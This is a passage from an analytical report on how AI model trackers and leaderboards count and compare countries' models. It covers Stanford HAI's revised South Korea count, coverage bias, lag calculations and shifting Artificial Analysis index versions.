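This kind of change is normal for a catalogue that is still being expanded with older models. SPRi's *AI Index 2025의 주요 내용 및 시사점*, a summary by a South Korean software policy institute, lists 62 notable models for 2024. A year later, Stanford HAI's chart showed 98 for the same year. That 58% increase is close to the 60% rise in South Korea's 2025 count, from five to eight. Some of the 36 extra models may have come from changes to Epoch's criteria rather than late discoveries. Either way, the count that governments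 and newspapers quote, the one for the most recent year, is provisional.

In both versions of its 2026 report, Stanford HAI warns that the list is curated by hand and isn't a census, and advises looking for patterns within the data. The chapter as first published, *Research and Development* (2026), also notes in a footnote that Epoch continually adds new and historic models. These warnings are fair, but a government that wants to announce that it ranks third has little reason to repeat them.

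The count was also a poor guide to which Korean developer had the best model. In August 2026, Edaily reported how four Korean companies' models had scored on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index. Motif 3, from Motif Technologies, came first with 47 points, while Upstage's model had 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Upstage and SK Telecom, whose models were missing from the first version of Stanford's AI Index, scored higher than LG, which had four models in it. Motif had released a language model in 2025 but wasn't among the corrected eight. The August scores are for newer models, so they don't show that Stanford should have counted Motif for 2025. According to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), the government's own evaluation ranked Motif last of the four, and the company objected.

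Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index, made a similar distinction that September in an interview with 김 (2026), *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야*. Sajadieh said that the index doesn't rank countries' overall competitiveness and that a country's position depends on the measure. Korean-language models had kept appearing, but none had reached the top of the global benchmarks that the index follows.

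### Corrections on request

The correction fixed a real error, assuming the three models met Epoch's criteria for notable models. Press reports of the ministry's announcement don't specify which criterion each model met, but Epoch's database has a field for this, so anyone can look it up. The criteria leave staff some discretion, but there is no evidence that Epoch or Stanford lowered the standard for South Korea.

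A bigger concern is that some errors are more likely to be reported than others. All three missing models came from a government project that supports companies in building models independently of foreign technology. (A notable model doesn't necessarily meet that aim, and the government had to rule on whether Naver's did.) Because of the project, the ministry had a list of the models, a political interest in the result and staff who could write to Stanford. A private company in a country with no such project would have to notice the omission itself.

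Suppose two countries each released ten notable models and a catalogue found seven from each. If only one country's government reports its missing three, the catalogue will list ten models for that country and seven for the other. The catalogue is now more complete and every entry is correct, but it shows a difference between the countries that doesn't exist.

South Korea has since made checking routine. On June 30, 2026, the ministry and the National Information Society Agency, a public body, opened an AI policy center, partly to collect data on Korean models and supply it to the organizations that produce foreign indexes. This should reduce the delay before Korean models appear in those indexes. It may also widen the gap in coverage between South Korea and countries without such an office.

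No other government is known to have asked Stanford for a similar recount, although a private request would leave no public trace. The Korean requests became known because the ministry publicized them and local journalists reported on them.

Trackers could avoid relying on complaints by searching for every country's models in the same way. For example, Epoch could ask a local expert in each country to check its list before Stanford HAI takes its annual copy. Alternatively, Stanford HAI could publish draft counts and accept corrections from anyone until a fixed date. A draft would still favor governments that pay attention, but the others would know when to check the counts.

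### India, Japan, the Gulf states and China

The revised AI Index, with data from April 22, 2026, shows no notable models for 2025 from India, Japan or any Gulf state. It also shows none from Russia, whose models are harder for outsiders to test. Its chart includes only selected countries and territories, so a country missing from it may still have had a notable model.

The evidence for 2024 is stronger. SPRi's summary of the 2025 edition lists 40 models from the United States, 15 from China, three from France and one each from Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. These add up to 62, the world total. India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates therefore had none in that count, unless the totals match only by coincidence because a model with authors in several countries was counted more than once.

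A country may have no notable models listed even if none were overlooked. The Emirates had four foundation models in the 2024 edition and no notable models in the 2025 edition, but the two editions counted different things. To find an omission, someone has to search the catalogue for a particular model by name and developer, then check whether Epoch has marked it as notable. If the model isn't there, Epoch has probably overlooked it. If it's there but unmarked, Epoch may have considered it and decided that it didn't qualify.

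Some candidates for such a search appear in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, a July 2026 survey of models from outside the United States. They would run into different problems:

- **PLaMo**, from the Japanese company Preferred Networks, has specialized versions for finance, healthcare and manufacturing. A general index might give it little credit for those skills.
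- **Rakuten's models** are mainly for Japanese speakers, so tests in English would miss much of their value.
- **Fugu Ultra**, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. A tracker would have to decide whether that makes it a model in its own right, and Arena's rule about first-party foundation models might exclude it.
- **Falcon**, from the United Arab Emirates, is a family of models whose developers focus partly on small devices. Small models are cheaper to train, so they are less likely to meet Epoch's cost criterion.

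Epoch could list all four in its catalogue and still be right to leave some off the notable list. The country totals can't show which of these explanations applies to a missing country.

The AI Index counts some Chinese models that are available mainly through domestic services. For 2025, it credits ByteDance, whose Doubao assistant mainly serves users in China, with three notable models, and Baidu and Ant Group with one each. Its chart of training compute also includes Doubao-pro.

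Leaderboards are more restrictive than the AI Index. Arena's October 2026 access rules exclude models available only through a Chinese app. The AI Index can therefore credit China with a model that Arena's visitors never get to compare with an American one. How much this matters depends on whether China's best models are among those that foreigners can't use, which neither kind of tracker can establish alone.

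### Leaderboards for a single language

National-language leaderboards test how well models work in a particular language, which an index made up mainly of English tests can't measure. The Institute of the Estonian Language runs one called *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*. Its six benchmarks cover language, knowledge, alignment and safety, and include tests of idioms, terminology, trivia and resistance to propaganda. The institute publishes the results along with each model's provider and release date.

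The leaderboard measures how well models perform in Estonian, so an Estonian school or ministry could use the results to choose a model built in any country. The results don't measure Estonia's ability to build models, since the top-ranked model could be American.

Comparing overall scores can mislead even within the leaderboard. Each one is a plain average of whatever scores a model has on the six benchmarks, and the institute tells readers not to treat a blank as zero. Suppose model A scores 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30, for an average of 55. Model B has scores for only the first two benchmarks, 78 and 68, for an average of 73. Model B ranks higher even though it did worse than model A on both benchmarks they share. The data include the number of benchmarks behind each average, so readers can limit comparisons to models with all six scores.

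Merging these scores with a global index is harder, because a score of 60 on Estonian idioms isn't comparable to a score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. If enough models have been run on both sets of tests, a statistician can try to put the results on one scale, as Epoch does for the ECI. But this assumes that both sets measure roughly the same ability, which may not be true for a model built for one language.

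The ECI's formula shows what would go wrong. Suppose that general tests put a national model's capability at 125, and that an Estonian idiom test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. The model's expected score on the idiom test is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1(125-140)}}\approx 18\%$$

If its developer trained it on a great deal of Estonian text, it might score 70% instead. Taken alone, that result implies a capability of

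$$140+\frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{0.1}\approx 148$$

Fitting a single rating to all the tests would put the model between 125 and 148, overstating its general ability and understating its ability in Estonian. Separate ratings for the two would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

National leaderboards can still help global trackers find models they have missed, and a top score on one could help a model qualify as notable if Epoch recognizes the benchmark. One way a benchmark can gain recognition is by having submissions from several research groups. A leaderboard whose operator runs every test itself might not have these, even if it covers many models.

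## How do missing models distort a comparison between countries?

The effect of a missing model depends on which statistic the comparison uses. Omitting a model always lowers a country's model count, but it lowers the country's best score only if that model was its best. It can also make the lag between two countries look longer or shorter, depending on which country the model came from.

### Counts

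Suppose that a country has $N$ models that meet a catalogue's criteria, and that the catalogue's coverage of that country is $c$. The observed count is then $O=cN$. For two countries, A and B, the observed ratio is

$$\frac{O_A}{O_B}=\frac{N_A}{N_B}\times\frac{c_A}{c_B}$$

If the catalogue contains 60% of each country's models, both counts are too low but their ratio is correct. If it contains 90% of country A's models and 60% of country B's, the ratio of A's count to B's is 50% too high.

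The first version of Stanford HAI's 2026 count had 50 notable models for the United States and 5 for South Korea, a ratio of 10 to 1. The revision raised the totals to 59 and 8, which lowered the ratio to about 7.4 to 1. Correcting only the South Korean total would give 6.25 to 1, but that compares a corrected count with an uncorrected one.

If the revised totals are complete, the first version covered 85% of American models, 86% of Chinese models and 62.5% of South Korean ones. Coverage of the United States and China was almost equal, so the ratio of American to Chinese models barely changed, from 1.67 to 1.69, even though both counts rose by about a sixth. South Korea gained three models but stayed third, because it had started 25 behind China and four ahead of the next country.

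Ranks further down are much less stable. In the first version, four countries and territories had one model each, and a second model would have put any of them alone in fourth place. DigitalToday reported that South Korea had risen from fourth place to third. The earlier rank was based on a single model from 2024, and South Korea would have had no rank if Epoch AI had missed that model.

Small counts are unreliable even when coverage is equal. Suppose a catalogue has an 80% chance of finding any given model, whatever its country. It will usually list between 37 and 43 models for a country that has 50. A country with only one model has a 20% chance of being left out entirely. With four such countries, there is a 59% chance that the catalogue leaves out at least one.

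### The best model

A country's observed best score is the highest score among its listed models. Leaving a model out can only lower this score or leave it unchanged. When it lowers the score, the error is the difference between the missing model's score and the highest listed score.

That distance varies widely between countries. The table uses ECI scores that Epoch AI accessed on September 1, 2026, to show what would happen if each country's best model were missing.

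| Country | Best model | Next best | Loss in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 0.8 |
| China | Kimi K3 (157.3) | Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) | 0.9 |
| France | Mistral Medium 3.5 (142.5) | Mistral Medium 3 (135.3) | 7.2 |

The United States and China each have several companies close to their national best, so leaving out one model would hardly affect how either country compares. France depends on one company, Mistral, and if its best model were left out, France would be judged by Mistral's next-best rated model, which was almost a year older.

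Epoch's data include no South Korean model, so South Korea has no best score on the index. The United Arab Emirates' best score belongs to a Falcon model from September 2023, and the newest Emirati model in the data dates from May 2024. Comparing the Emirates' best score with America's would mostly measure how long ago anyone had collected enough results on an Emirati model.

### The lag

To turn a gap in scores into a lag, an analyst needs to know how fast the best models improve. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. If the best model from the country behind is missing, and it scores $\Delta$ points more than the best one listed, the lag looks too long by

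$$\frac{\Delta}{14}\times 12\ \text{months}$$

Leaving out a model that scores 4 points higher than a country's best listed model adds about 3.4 months to that country's measured lag. Leaving out Mistral Medium 3.5 would add 6.2 months to France's lag. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, so a 4-point omission would have added eight months.

These figures assume steady progress, but real progress comes in jumps. GPT-5 was the first model to reach 150, in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro was the first to reach 154, in December, so by release dates the same 4 points took 4.1 months. Ratings are also uncertain. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, or more than four months of progress. A 4-point omission therefore matters about as much as the uncertainty over a model that Epoch has rated.

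Unreleased models in the leading country bias the lag in the other direction. If its companies have something better than the public can use, the country behind has further to go than released models suggest. Let $G$ be the gap between the two countries' best released models, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the number of points by which each country's best unreleased model beats its best released one. With A as the leader, the lag between the best models that exist is

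$$\frac{G+h_A-h_B}{14}\times 12\ \text{months}$$

In the earlier example of two invented countries, Northland's best released model scored 152 and Southland's 147. If their index rises at the same rate as the ECI, Southland appears to be 4.3 months behind. But Northland's best unreleased model scored 153 and Southland's 158, so Southland was really 4.3 months ahead. If Northland's best unreleased model had instead scored 158 and Southland's 148, Southland would have been 8.6 months behind.

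The two biases cancel only if both countries hold back equally large improvements, and there is little reason to expect that. A company with a commanding lead can delay a release for months of testing, while a challenger may need to release its best work at once to attract customers.

### Why the gaps aren't random

AI trackers are more likely to miss some models than others, which distorts comparisons between countries more than random gaps would. If every model were equally likely to be missing, ratios between large counts would be roughly right, and a tracker with 80% coverage would have an 80% chance of including a country's best model.

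The South Korean case suggests that coverage depends on how well a tracker's staff know a developer. Coverage also depends on how reliable the developer's servers are. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times and doesn't publish results spoiled by persistent failures, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A small company with unreliable servers is therefore more likely than Google to go unranked.

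A model's ability also affects how likely it is to be missing, but not always in the same direction. Trackers give priority to models that might be at the frontier, so they miss more of the weak ones. Companies have a reason to keep disappointing models out of public tests, whereas a military laboratory might hide an unusually good one. An analyst therefore can't assume that missing models resemble the listed ones.

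Epoch's list goes back to 2023 and includes a model rated 54, so low ability can't explain why South Korean models are missing from it. South Korea also had at least one fairly strong model by then, Motif 3, which scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index.

Filling the gap by converting that 47 into an ECI score could introduce a large error, as three other models show. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 points and both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 53. Their ECI scores are 156.2, 152.0 and 155.2, respectively. GPT-5.6 Luna therefore has the lowest Intelligence Index score of the three but the highest ECI score, and models within one point of each other on the Intelligence Index differ by up to 4.2 points on ECI, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of lag.

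### Calculating bounds

A safer approach is to work out the highest and lowest values that the evidence allows. For a count, the lower bound is the number of listed models. The upper bound adds every unlisted model that might qualify. If country A has up to $m_A$ such models and country B has up to $m_B$, then

$$\frac{O_A}{O_B+m_B}\le\frac{N_A}{N_B}\le\frac{O_A+m_A}{O_B}$$

Suppose someone had checked the first version of Stanford HAI's count and found nine American candidates and three South Korean ones, the same numbers that the revision later added. The ratio of American to South Korean models would have been between 6.25 (50/8) and 11.8 (59/5). The revised ratio of 7.4 falls within this range. The lower end, 6.25, is correct only if all the South Korean candidates qualify and none of the American ones do.

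The range is wide, but it is still enough to answer some questions, such as whether South Korea ranked third. South Korea would have had between five and eight models. China had at least 30, and a country with one listed model would have needed four more to reach five. South Korea's third place was therefore safe unless another country had several missing models that nobody had thought of.

Candidates for the missing models must come from an actual search. Dividing a country's count by an assumed coverage rate, such as 60%, doesn't work when the count is zero, because the result is still zero. South Korea had no models listed in Stanford HAI's 2024 count of foundation models.

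For a country's best model, the lower bound is the best listed score minus its margin of error. An upper bound needs outside evidence. On the August version of the Artificial Analysis index, Motif 3 scored 5 points less than GPT-5.6 Luna and 6 less than the other two models in the comparison above. If Motif 3's ECI is also no higher than the best of those three, it is at most 156.2, and Motif 3 would have been at least 5.4 months behind Claude Fable 5. That assumption could be wrong, because the two indexes agree only loosely. A lower bound on Motif 3's ECI would require a model with a known ECI that Motif 3 had beaten on the same version of the index.

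The same method works for a lag. Northland's best released model is 5 points ahead of Southland's. Suppose the evidence shows that Northland's unreleased models are at most 6 points better than its released ones, and that any model missing from Southland's list is at most 4 points better than its best listed one. The lag is then between

$$\frac{5-4}{14}\times 12\approx 0.9\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{5+6}{14}\times 12\approx 9.4\ \text{months}$$

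The evidence supports an estimate that Northland leads by one to nine months, but not a figure as precise as 4.3 months. If nobody can put a limit on how capable Southland's hidden models are, the range has no lower end and an analyst can't justify saying that Northland is ahead.

### Unequal treatment on a leaderboard

Leaderboards can also treat models unequally after listing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, using about 2 million battles (votes between two models' answers). The battles covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

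Singh and colleagues' most serious finding was that Arena let some developers test many variants of a model under code names and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in one month before it released Llama 4, and named Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the other main beneficiaries.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 variants were identical and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score would then be about 20 points too high on average, nearly three times the gap between Arena's top two text models in November 2026. The same effect can inflate the top score of a country with many listed models, because it has more chances of a lucky score.

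Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. Another 41 models, which the study classed as fully open-source, shared 8.9%. On some days, Arena's sampling rate for a model from OpenAI or Google reached 34%, about ten times the highest rate for the nonprofit Allen AI.

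Ten times as many votes cut the random error in a model's rating to about a third, but extra votes don't raise the rating by themselves. The unfair advantage comes from the visitors' requests, which a developer can use for training. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The effect on public rankings could be smaller, because ArenaHard isn't the live leaderboard.

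Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. Its official list of retired models had 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Removals can make ratings less reliable because Arena's method compares models partly through the opponents they share. If Arena removes old models and visitors start asking harder questions, a rating from last year may not mean the same as one from today.

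The study compares companies and licences rather than countries, but the four companies it names as beneficiaries of private testing are all American, so Arena probably overstated the American lead in this period. The advantage went to large companies rather than to American developers in general, since Allen AI is also American and did not share it. Developers that released open weights were at a disadvantage wherever they were based.

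The paper recommended that Arena publish every private score, limit private variants (to three at a time, for example), and remove open and closed models at the same rate. Arena defended private testing as open to every developer, and its October 2026 policy still keeps the results private. Arena collects new votes after a release, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help a developer that could test only one variant compete with a rival that tried 27 and released the one visitors liked best.

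### When the index changes

In August 2026, press reports described Motif 3 as the best model from outside the United States and China, with 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Two months later, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) described Mistral Large 4 the same way, though it had 38 points. The two scores come from different versions of the index, so the lower score does not by itself show that the second report was mistaken.

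Motif 3's score is from version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index (Kim, 2026, *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*). The score for Mistral's preview model is from version 4.3.2 (蕃新聞, 2026, *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分*). Artificial Analysis made the index much harder between those versions. Version 4.2, announced on September 4, dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered and added difficult office work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.3 followed the same month with harder programming tasks.

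Three models with scores on both scales show the effect. The August scores come from Willison and from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the September ones from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |

Motif 3 would have scored between 30 and 35 if it had lost 12 to 17 points, or between 32 and 38 if it had kept the same proportion of its score as these models did. Opper's *Motif 3*, a page from a company that sells access to models, gives 33.6 on an unnamed "previous version" of the index. The tests listed there suggest that this was one of the September or October versions. Mistral Large 4 was therefore probably about four points ahead of Motif 3 on a comparable scale, and only the most generous conversion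 makes them equal.

Both statements therefore hold. Motif 3 had the top score outside the United States and China in August, before Mistral launched its model. Mistral Large 4 took the lead in October, unless Artificial Analysis had meanwhile rated a stronger model that the press overlooked. In its launch announcement, Mistral claimed a clear lead only over open-weight models from the United States and Europe, which doesn't cover South Korea.

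The Mistral preview's score of 38 was out of date three weeks later, when version 5.0 came out on October 27 and the score fell to 25. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that twelve models with open or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The gap between Mistral's preview and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 20 points to 33, although neither model had changed.

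Most of Mistral's fall came from new tests rather than new category weights. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, lists Mistral Large 4's scores on version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions, which average 26 when weighted equally. With version 4.3's weights, the same scores would give about 28, so the change in weights explains only around two points. The totals alone can't show whether open-weight developers tuned their models to the old public tests or their models are worse at the new tasks.

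Earlier versions of the index caused similar confusion. Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* reported a score of 58 for Solar Pro 2, from the South Korean startup Upstage, in July 2025. By December, the newspaper's *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark* reported 38. The index had moved from version 2.0 to 3.0 between the two articles. A month later, version 4.0 cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

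A new version can also create new gaps, because Artificial Analysis can only rerun models that are still available. On version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *Motif 3 (Beta) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석* shows no score for the beta version of Motif 3 and lists the reason as "No publicly available API". Someone who compared countries using only the newest version would miss this model.

### How South Korea came third

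On August 26, 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that South Korea was clearly third in AI, behind the United States and China. It considered both the country's best scores and how many of its companies had built capable models. Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* lists four companies with at least 30 points: Motif with 47, Upstage with 42, SK Telecom with 35 and LG AI Research with 31. Motif and Upstage had the highest scores of any developers outside the United States and China. *AAII* (Kim, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis also mentioned Trillion Labs and the telecom company KT, which were building their own families of models.

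Ranking countries by both their best score and their number of companies with at least 30 points makes the ranking less sensitive to a missing model. If Artificial Analysis had never tested Motif 3, South Korea's best score would have dropped from 47 to Upstage's 42, still the highest outside the two leading countries, and three South Korean companies would still have had at least 30 points. In a ranking by best score alone, South Korea would have lost that position when Mistral Large 4 came out in October, but it would still have had more companies with at least 30 points than a country with only one.

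The number of capable developers depends on the threshold an analyst chooses, and a threshold chosen for one version can't be applied unchanged to another. LG passed 30 by one point. If the four models lost between 12 and 17 points, as the three models in the table did, SK Telecom and LG would fall well below 30 on version 4.3, and Upstage would reach it only with the smallest loss. South Korea would then have one or two capable developers instead of four, although its models hadn't changed. To compare the number over time, an analyst would have to convert the threshold along with the scores.

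Ha Jung-woo, by then a former presidential adviser on AI, made a bolder claim. He said that South Korea had overtaken the United States in open-weight models and ranked second. This is plausible if it refers to each country's best model. In mid-October, Artificial Analysis named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the leading American open-weight model, with 26 points. Motif 3's 33.6 on what was probably a similar version would have beaten it comfortably. The claim says nothing about closed models, where the United States was far ahead. Claude Opus 5 had 63 points in August, 16 more than Motif 3. (Money Today attributes the 63 to Claude Opus 4.6, but Artificial Analysis' own announcement names Opus 5.)

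## Why do trackers disagree about the gap between the United States and China?

In 2026, most trackers put the best American model ahead of the best Chinese one but disagreed about how far. Stanford HAI wrote in its AI Index that the gap "has effectively closed" and put it at 2.7%. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

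Later estimates vary just as much. In July, the blogger scaling01 measured the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at about one and a half months on one index and about five months on another (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that, on a new scale from Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's next model had matched a closed American model within 93 days.

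| Date | Source | Models compared | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best of each country, day by day | ECI | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Stanford HAI | Claude Opus 4.6, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Arena votes | 39 points, or 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2, GLM-5.2 | Nine tests in four fields | About 6 months |
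| July 2026 | scaling01 | Leading American models, Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Leading American models, Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 27, 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 5.5, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index 5.0 | 12 points (3 on version 4.3) |
| December 2026 | EconoTimes | A closed American model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index v1 | 93 days |

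### What a gap of 2.7% means

Stanford HAI took its 2.7% figure from Arena's text ranking in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

The percentage means very little, because only the differences between Arena ratings matter and the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the models' win rates unchanged but shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%. Stanford HAI also doesn't divide by the same score each time. Its chapter gives the 49-point gap between the best closed and best open-weight models as 3.3% in one place, which matches dividing by the higher score, and 3.4% in another, which matches dividing by the lower one.

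The expected win rate is more informative. On the usual Elo scale, it is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}}\approx 0.56$$

Arena's visitors should therefore prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. In February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points, the figure would have been just under 51.

The same ratings also give a rough estimate of the lag in months. The top American score on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap is about five months of progress. This is only approximate because Arena's ratings can drift as its models and visitors change, but it is close to the lags that Epoch AI and CAISI report. Much of the apparent conflict between "effectively closed" and "seven months behind" comes from the choice of unit. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model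 Performance, Report Finds* (2026) fits the win rate well as a headline, but a reader could easily take it to mean that China had caught up.

Other published percentages use different scales. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts cited LiveBench, which scores models by their correct answers, so a score of zero means that a model got nothing right. A 6% gap on such a test could be 80% correct against 75%, while in Arena ratings it would be about 88 points, or a 62% win rate for the higher-rated model.

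In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. Both figures could be right, because a small difference in scores can take many months to close.

### How scores become months

Epoch AI calculates China's lag for each day and averages the results. For a given date, it takes the best Chinese model and measures the time since the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had launched in March 2023.

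A lag calculated this way depends heavily on when it is measured. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, the July version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 145.3. It came out four months after a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that scored 144.0, and by then OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8. No Chinese model beat Qwen's score by as much as a tenth of a point that year, so by late December the lag behind Gemini had grown from four months to nine.

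The seven-month average also covers three years, including the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, so it isn't an estimate of the current lag. Newer scores suggest a shorter lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, at 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). That puts Kimi K2.6 between five and eight months behind. By September 1, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, or about four and a half months at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the frontier.

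The lag for Kimi K2.6 is a range because no American model had exactly the same score. Measuring from the American model just above it gives the shorter figure, and measuring from the one just below gives the longer. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. This method is less sensitive to the date of the last release, but it can hide a real change of pace. For Kimi K3, the fitted lines gave lags of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI, both longer than the figures from neighboring models.

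All these lags measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Some readers may care more about how long China will take to match the current American leader, which requires a forecast. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in March 2027. That is a lag of 11 months, with a range from 8.7 to 14.4, or about twice the backward-looking lag. Trackers can therefore report gaps of five months and eleven months for the same two countries at the same time.

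### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI used nine tests in five fields, including the private PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
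| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and maximum thinking. For tasks that involve using tools, it gave every model the same supporting software and a fixed token budget. It tested DeepSeek's model on only a sample of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, so the 32% is an estimate.

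To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler relative of the ECI's method. Each model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

This formula has no slope, unlike the ECI's, and it applies to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and split each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested on only nine.

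On the resulting scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, each with a margin of error of 27 or 28 points. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's closest American match was GPT-5, which is why the lag is given as eight months. Across its whole chart, CAISI found that the best American models tended to lead the best Chinese ones by roughly the same amount.

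DeepSeek's own results, which implied a lag of only two months, differ from CAISI's mainly in the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience, PUMaC and the other two mathematics contests. It scored 14 to 17 percentage points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

Weighting also affects the gap, because CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 are each the only test in their field and so count for more when fields are weighted equally. A plain average of the nine scores puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 4.8 percentage points behind Opus 4.6. Averaging within each field first, as CAISI did, widens the gap to 7.7 points. CAISI's method is reasonable, since the three school mathematics contests measure much the same skill, but someone else could use the same scores to argue for a shorter lag.

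CAISI's July assessment put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the United States, two months less than the lag it reported in April. The difference doesn't show that China had caught up by two months, because CAISI had dropped abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 the most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

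### Can a government judge its rivals?

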